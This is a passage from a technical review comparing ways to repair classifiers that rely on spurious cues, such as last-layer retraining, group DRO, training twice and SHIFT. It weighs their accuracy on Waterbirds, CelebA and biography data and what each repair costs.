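$$\min_\theta \sum_n w_n\,\ell_n(\theta), \qquad w_n = \lambda \text{ if example } n \text{ is in } E, \text{ otherwise } 1.$$

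Here $\ell_n$ is the second network's loss on example $n$.

The method assumes that the first network relies on the cue and that its errors are therefore mostly examples in which the cue and the label disagree. On Waterbirds, $E$ included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These made up 19.1% of $E$, or about 49 of its 257 images.

More than half of $E$ consisted of waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassified them because waterbirds are rare in the training data. Leaving these images out of $E$ lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so the method seems to work partly by balancing the classes.

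### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a biased network has usually learned the core feature and merely gives it too little weight. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different skews and tested them on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey:

| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
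|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last row is an ambiguous set. The network in that row misclassified most of its worst group, but when the images had no background, it recognized the birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replace only the network's final layer. The new layer is a logistic regression on the network's features, fitted to a small set of examples in which the groups are equally common. They take this set from the validation data, keeping every example of the smallest group and sampling the others down to the same size. They repeat this with ten different samples and average the weights. A penalty on the weights' absolute values removes features that don't help, and its strength is the only setting to choose.

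Last-layer retraining gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is slightly above the 91.9% of the oracle, a network trained on a balanced version of the dataset.

Pretraining on ImageNet may have taught the network about birds before it was trained on Waterbirds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. Each image had an easy cue, a 0 or a 1, in the top half and a harder core feature in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer fitted on balanced data still recovered the core feature well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or a truck. If an easy cue is always available, a network may never learn a difficult core feature well enough for a new last layer to make much use of it.

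### The scores and what they depend on

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The first two columns show the figures that Liu et al. and Kirichenko et al. reported, and the next two show results from Idrissi et al., who tuned every method the same way.

| Method | Cue labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Waterbirds, same tuning | CelebA, same tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% | 85.5% | 79.7% |
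| Reweighted classes | None | – | – | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Training twice | None | 86.7% | 81.1% | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Reweighted groups | All images | – | – | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Subsampled groups | All images | – | – | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | All images | 91.4% | 88.9% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images | 92.9% | 88.3% | – | – |

Accuracy under ordinary training differs by more than 32 points between the two CelebA columns, a larger gap than the one between most of the repairs. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, then chose the settings and stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. With models chosen this way, training twice did no better than ordinary training on either dataset. A method may therefore show a large gain over a "standard" classifier only because the standard classifier was not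 tuned carefully.

These scores date from 2021 and 2022 and come from ResNet-50, an image network that was already several years old, so they show how the methods compared but not what is achievable now. The methods are still reference points. Enouen and Galhotra used training twice as a baseline in 2025, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, also from 2025, builds on group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues extended last-layer retraining in 2023 to work without a group-balanced set. The extension upweights held-out training examples on which the network has a high loss.

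### Group labels used for tuning

Every method in the table used cue labels on the validation data to choose settings, even methods that need no cue labels for training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 10 points for subsampled groups and by 20 for training twice. Training twice then scored about 54%, below ordinary training at 58%.

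Liu and colleagues found the same dependence in their own method. Without cue labels for tuning, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. It needed few labels, though. With 119 labelled validation images from Waterbirds it scored 86.9%, and with about 60 it scored 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 images were enough.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that anyone who has such labels should train on them rather than only use them for tuning. Last-layer retraining does this, which may be why it can beat methods that use far more labels.

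Some internal fixes also relied on cleaner data. Heo and colleagues and Viviano and colleagues chose their settings using data in which the training set's spurious correlation did not hold, and *Decoding Dark Matter* used a balanced set to pick which features to ablate. A developer who has such data might get more from training on it than from using it to tune an internal fix.

The results for SHIFT are more trustworthy, since Marks and colleagues did not tune its training settings. The results for CBDebug, which uses permutation weighting to turn a user's verdicts on concepts into training weights, also seem trustworthy. Its main setting controls how many images it alters, and Enouen and Galhotra mostly left this at 2. On Waterbirds with the post-hoc model, worst-group accuracy was 58.3% at 2 and 62.5% at 10, so they evidently did not choose the value that scored best on the rare groups.

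### Comparisons on the same data

Enouen and Galhotra ran the most direct comparison between concept verdicts and data fixes that use no cue labels. They applied both to PIP-Net, the bottleneck model whose concepts are image patches.

One of the data fixes was training twice. The other was Learning from Failure, a 2020 method by Nam and colleagues that trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss that favours examples it already finds easy, which pushes it towards the cue. If $\ell_B$ is the first network's loss on an example and $\ell_D$ the second's, the second network gives the example the weight

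$$\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}.$$

An example with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75, while one with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 gets 0.25. Training the second network therefore gives more weight to examples where the cue predicts the wrong label.

| Repair | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 52.4% ± 2.0 |
| Training twice | 71.7% ± 2.6 | 51.9% ± 1.6 |
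| Learning from Failure | 75.4% ± 0.8 | 56.0% ± 1.4 |
| Concept removal | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 55.0% ± 2.6 |
| CBDebug | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 57.3% ± 3.1 |

Deleting the concepts did slightly worse than Learning from Failure on both datasets, even though a person had judged 100 to 200 concepts and Learning from Failure needs no human judgement. CBDebug, which uses the person's judgements to change the training data, did best, although its lead on MetaShift is well within the spread. These results suggest that the judgements contain useful information about the cue, but that deleting concepts is a poor way to use it, at least in a concept bottleneck.

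Enouen and Galhotra tuned both data fixes by average validation accuracy, which is fair to CBDebug. This may even have favoured the data fixes on Waterbirds, where the standard validation set has balanced backgrounds, so the average also reflects performance on the rare combinations. But the comparison omits refitting PIP-Net's last layer on a small balanced set with cue labels, which would probably have been the hardest data fix to beat. An ordinary ResNet-50 repaired this way reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, 13 points more than the debugged PIP-Net, though the two networks differ in too many ways for this to show which repair is better.

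The evidence for explanation penalties is mixed. On Heo and colleagues' harder version of Decoy MNIST, a gradient penalty clearly beat group DRO, but the masks marked the cue exactly and the cue was separate from the digit. On skin images, the CDEP penalty did only slightly better than leaving the patched images out of training. In these comparisons, a penalty had a clear advantage only where the researchers had planted the cue.

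Direction removal has less of an advantage over retraining in principle, because fitting the direction already requires cue labels. In the invented example with a leak, balanced data fully repaired the classifier whether we used them to fit LEACE or to refit the last layer. LEACE is preferable only when the examples with cue labels have no task labels, such as biographies from other occupations.

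### How much of the gap SHIFT closes

The classifier in the SHIFT experiments is a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and the oracle is the same layer trained on balanced biographies. The oracle is therefore last-layer retraining with ample disambiguating examples, so comparing a repair with the oracle compares it with the strongest data fix. The share of the gap between the original classifier and the oracle that a repair closes is the same as the removal score of Karvonen and colleagues, except that it uses worst-group accuracy instead of overall accuracy.

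Neither Marks and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report this share. The figures below are new arithmetic on the worst-group accuracies they published.

| Language model | SHIFT | SHIFT, then retraining | Concept bottleneck probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 76% | 96% | 64% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45% | about 100% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66% | about 100% | about 100% |

For example, SHIFT alone gives $(43.7 - 4.1)/(91.7 - 4.1) = 45\%$ for Gemma-2-2B. The Pythia row uses the original oracle score of 91.9%. Yin and colleagues list 91.4%, and using that score would change 76% to 77%.

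SHIFT with retraining performs as well as last-layer retraining on plentiful balanced data, but uses no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. No comparable result exists for the image datasets. Ablation alone performs much worse, and on the two larger models it does worse than a probe on 20 keywords.

The table does not show how many disambiguating biographies would have worked as well as SHIFT. A few hundred might well be enough, since Pythia's probe has only 512 weights and a balanced selection from about 1,200 validation images was enough for a larger layer on Waterbirds. Adding 10, 30, 100 and 300 such biographies to the ambiguous set, and refitting the probe each time, would show how many are needed to outperform SHIFT. This experiment would take little effort, and the lack of it is the largest gap in the case for SHIFT.

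### What each repair costs

The counts for the data fixes are for Waterbirds and CelebA in turn.

| Repair | Human judgements | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Group balancing, group DRO | 4,795 or 162,770 cue labels, plus validation | One full training run per setting tried |
| Training twice | About 1,200 or 20,000 cue labels; 119 or 993 sufficed | One short run and one full run per setting |
| Last-layer retraining | About 1,200 or 20,000 cue labels | One full run, then minutes |
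| Explanation penalty | A mask for each annotated image, from a few dozen to all | One slower run per setting |
| Concept deletion | 10–30 phrases or 100–200 patches | Almost none |
| SHIFT | 49–71 features | 4–15 minutes with existing autoencoders |

Training the autoencoders would take most of the compute SHIFT needs if nobody had released them. Even for Pythia-70M, it took about two billion tokens of text. Retraining the probe after the ablation takes little compute by comparison, so there is little reason to skip it. In the runs by Yin and colleagues, retraining added between 99 and 148 seconds, and on Gemma-2-2B it raised the share of the gap that SHIFT closed from 45% to 100%.

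Time per pass through the data can be a misleading measure of how much computation the data fixes need. Idrissi and colleagues report a median of 5 minutes per pass for subsampled groups and 39 for group DRO. But on Waterbirds, their best subsampled model made about 175 passes over 224 images, or 39,000 image presentations, while the best group DRO model made 6 passes over the full set, or 29,000. On CelebA, subsampling did need far less computation, with about 45,000 presentations compared with 2.5 million. The search for good settings multiplies all of these totals, since Idrissi and colleagues trained 250 models for each method and dataset.

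Human time is harder to compare, because it depends on how rare the disambiguating examples are. Suppose labelling a photograph for gender takes ten seconds and judging a feature takes one minute. In an hour, a person could label 360 photographs or judge 60 features, roughly the number judged in one run of SHIFT. In CelebA, the developer already knows who is blond, and 5.7% of the blond people in the training set are men, so an hour of labelling would find about 21 blond men. The validation set that Kirichenko and colleagues used contains around 200, and finding that many would take about ten hours.

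Halving the share of blond men doubles the time needed to find a given number of them, while the number of features to judge stays about the same. A biased network can shorten the search. When training twice was used on Waterbirds, about 26% of the waterbirds in the set of errors it collected were on land, compared with 5% of all waterbirds in the training data. Labelling the errors first would find waterbirds on land about five times as fast.

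### When no disambiguating examples exist

Group balancing and group DRO can't help on an ambiguous set, because it has no examples in which the spurious feature and the label disagree. Any errors found by training twice would also be on examples that fit the bias. The best evidence for an internal fix comes from this setting, where SHIFT with retraining closed at least 96% of the gap on all three language models.

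The strongest alternative to switching off a spurious cue inside the network is to retrain the last layer on a small dataset collected afterwards. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that, on the popular benchmarks, the network learns good enough features for this even without training examples that separate the cue from the core feature. The experiment with cars and trucks shows the limit of that claim. The same limit applies to internal fixes, since switching off the cue cannot supply a core feature that the network never learned.

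Sometimes a developer can do without such a set. When the test images showed the birds on grey, the worst-group accuracy of the network trained on the ambiguous version of Waterbirds rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. Cutting the bird out of each new photograph and placing it on grey would therefore have fixed the classifier without retraining or examples of waterbirds on land. This requires software that can outline birds reliably, and it works only for cues outside the bird.

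### When nobody knows the cue

Inspecting features or concepts can reveal a spurious cue that nobody had thought of, whereas group balancing and group DRO require someone to name the cue first. The evidence for this advantage is limited, because the people who judged the features for SHIFT already knew the cue, and the user studies of unknown cues had weak results.

Training twice is meant to work without knowledge of the cue, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tuning it still requires the developer to be aware of spurious correlations and define groups accordingly. Without this, the method did worse than ordinary training. Learning from Failure is a stronger rival to concept removal, which it matched or slightly beat on PIP-Net without cue labels. Reweighting the classes is simpler, and in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues its performance dropped less than that of training twice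 when the methods were tuned without cue labels. Learning from Failure and class reweighting both need at least some examples that contradict the cue. If the cue is unknown and no examples contradict it, inspection is the only one of these options left.

### When retraining is too costly

A data fix need not retrain the whole model, which weakens the argument that internal fixes are better because training a large model costs so much. Kirichenko and colleagues ran 1.2 million images through the network once, then fitted a new last layer on them in minutes on a single graphics processor. SHIFT, an internal fix, also needs a pass through the network, along with gradients, an autoencoder and a person to judge the features.

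Last-layer retraining is not enough when the network represents the core feature weakly. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognize objects by texture, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classified images by shape only 21% of the time when shape and texture conflicted. Fitting a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. An ablation would rely on the same weak features, so it is unlikely to do much better than a new last layer.

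An internal fix has a clearer advantage when there is no labelled training set, as when Gandelsman and colleagues ablated attention heads in CLIP. But the highest worst-group accuracy they reached on Waterbirds was 72.9%, and artifact projection, which also works without retraining, can considerably damage performance on clean images. A developer who has even a small balanced set would do better to fit a new last layer on it.

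### When nobody can edit the cue out of the input

Deleting a few words fixed the biography classifier about as well as SHIFT did, so the strongest case for changing the model's internals should come from cues that are hard to remove by editing the text. The opinion in a product review is a good candidate, but Karvonen and colleagues did not compare ablation with text editing, so the idea is plausible but largely untested.

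Instead of editing examples, a developer can find real ones that break the spurious correlation. If a classifier associates books with positive reviews, negative book reviews do this, and last-layer retraining can use them unedited. This is the strongest alternative to the interpretability methods when such reviews exist. If there are none, a current language model could probably write them or reverse the opinion in existing reviews, which was much less practical when most of these methods appeared. However, generated reviews might differ from real ones in other ways that predict the label, and a classifier could then learn those differences as new spurious cues.
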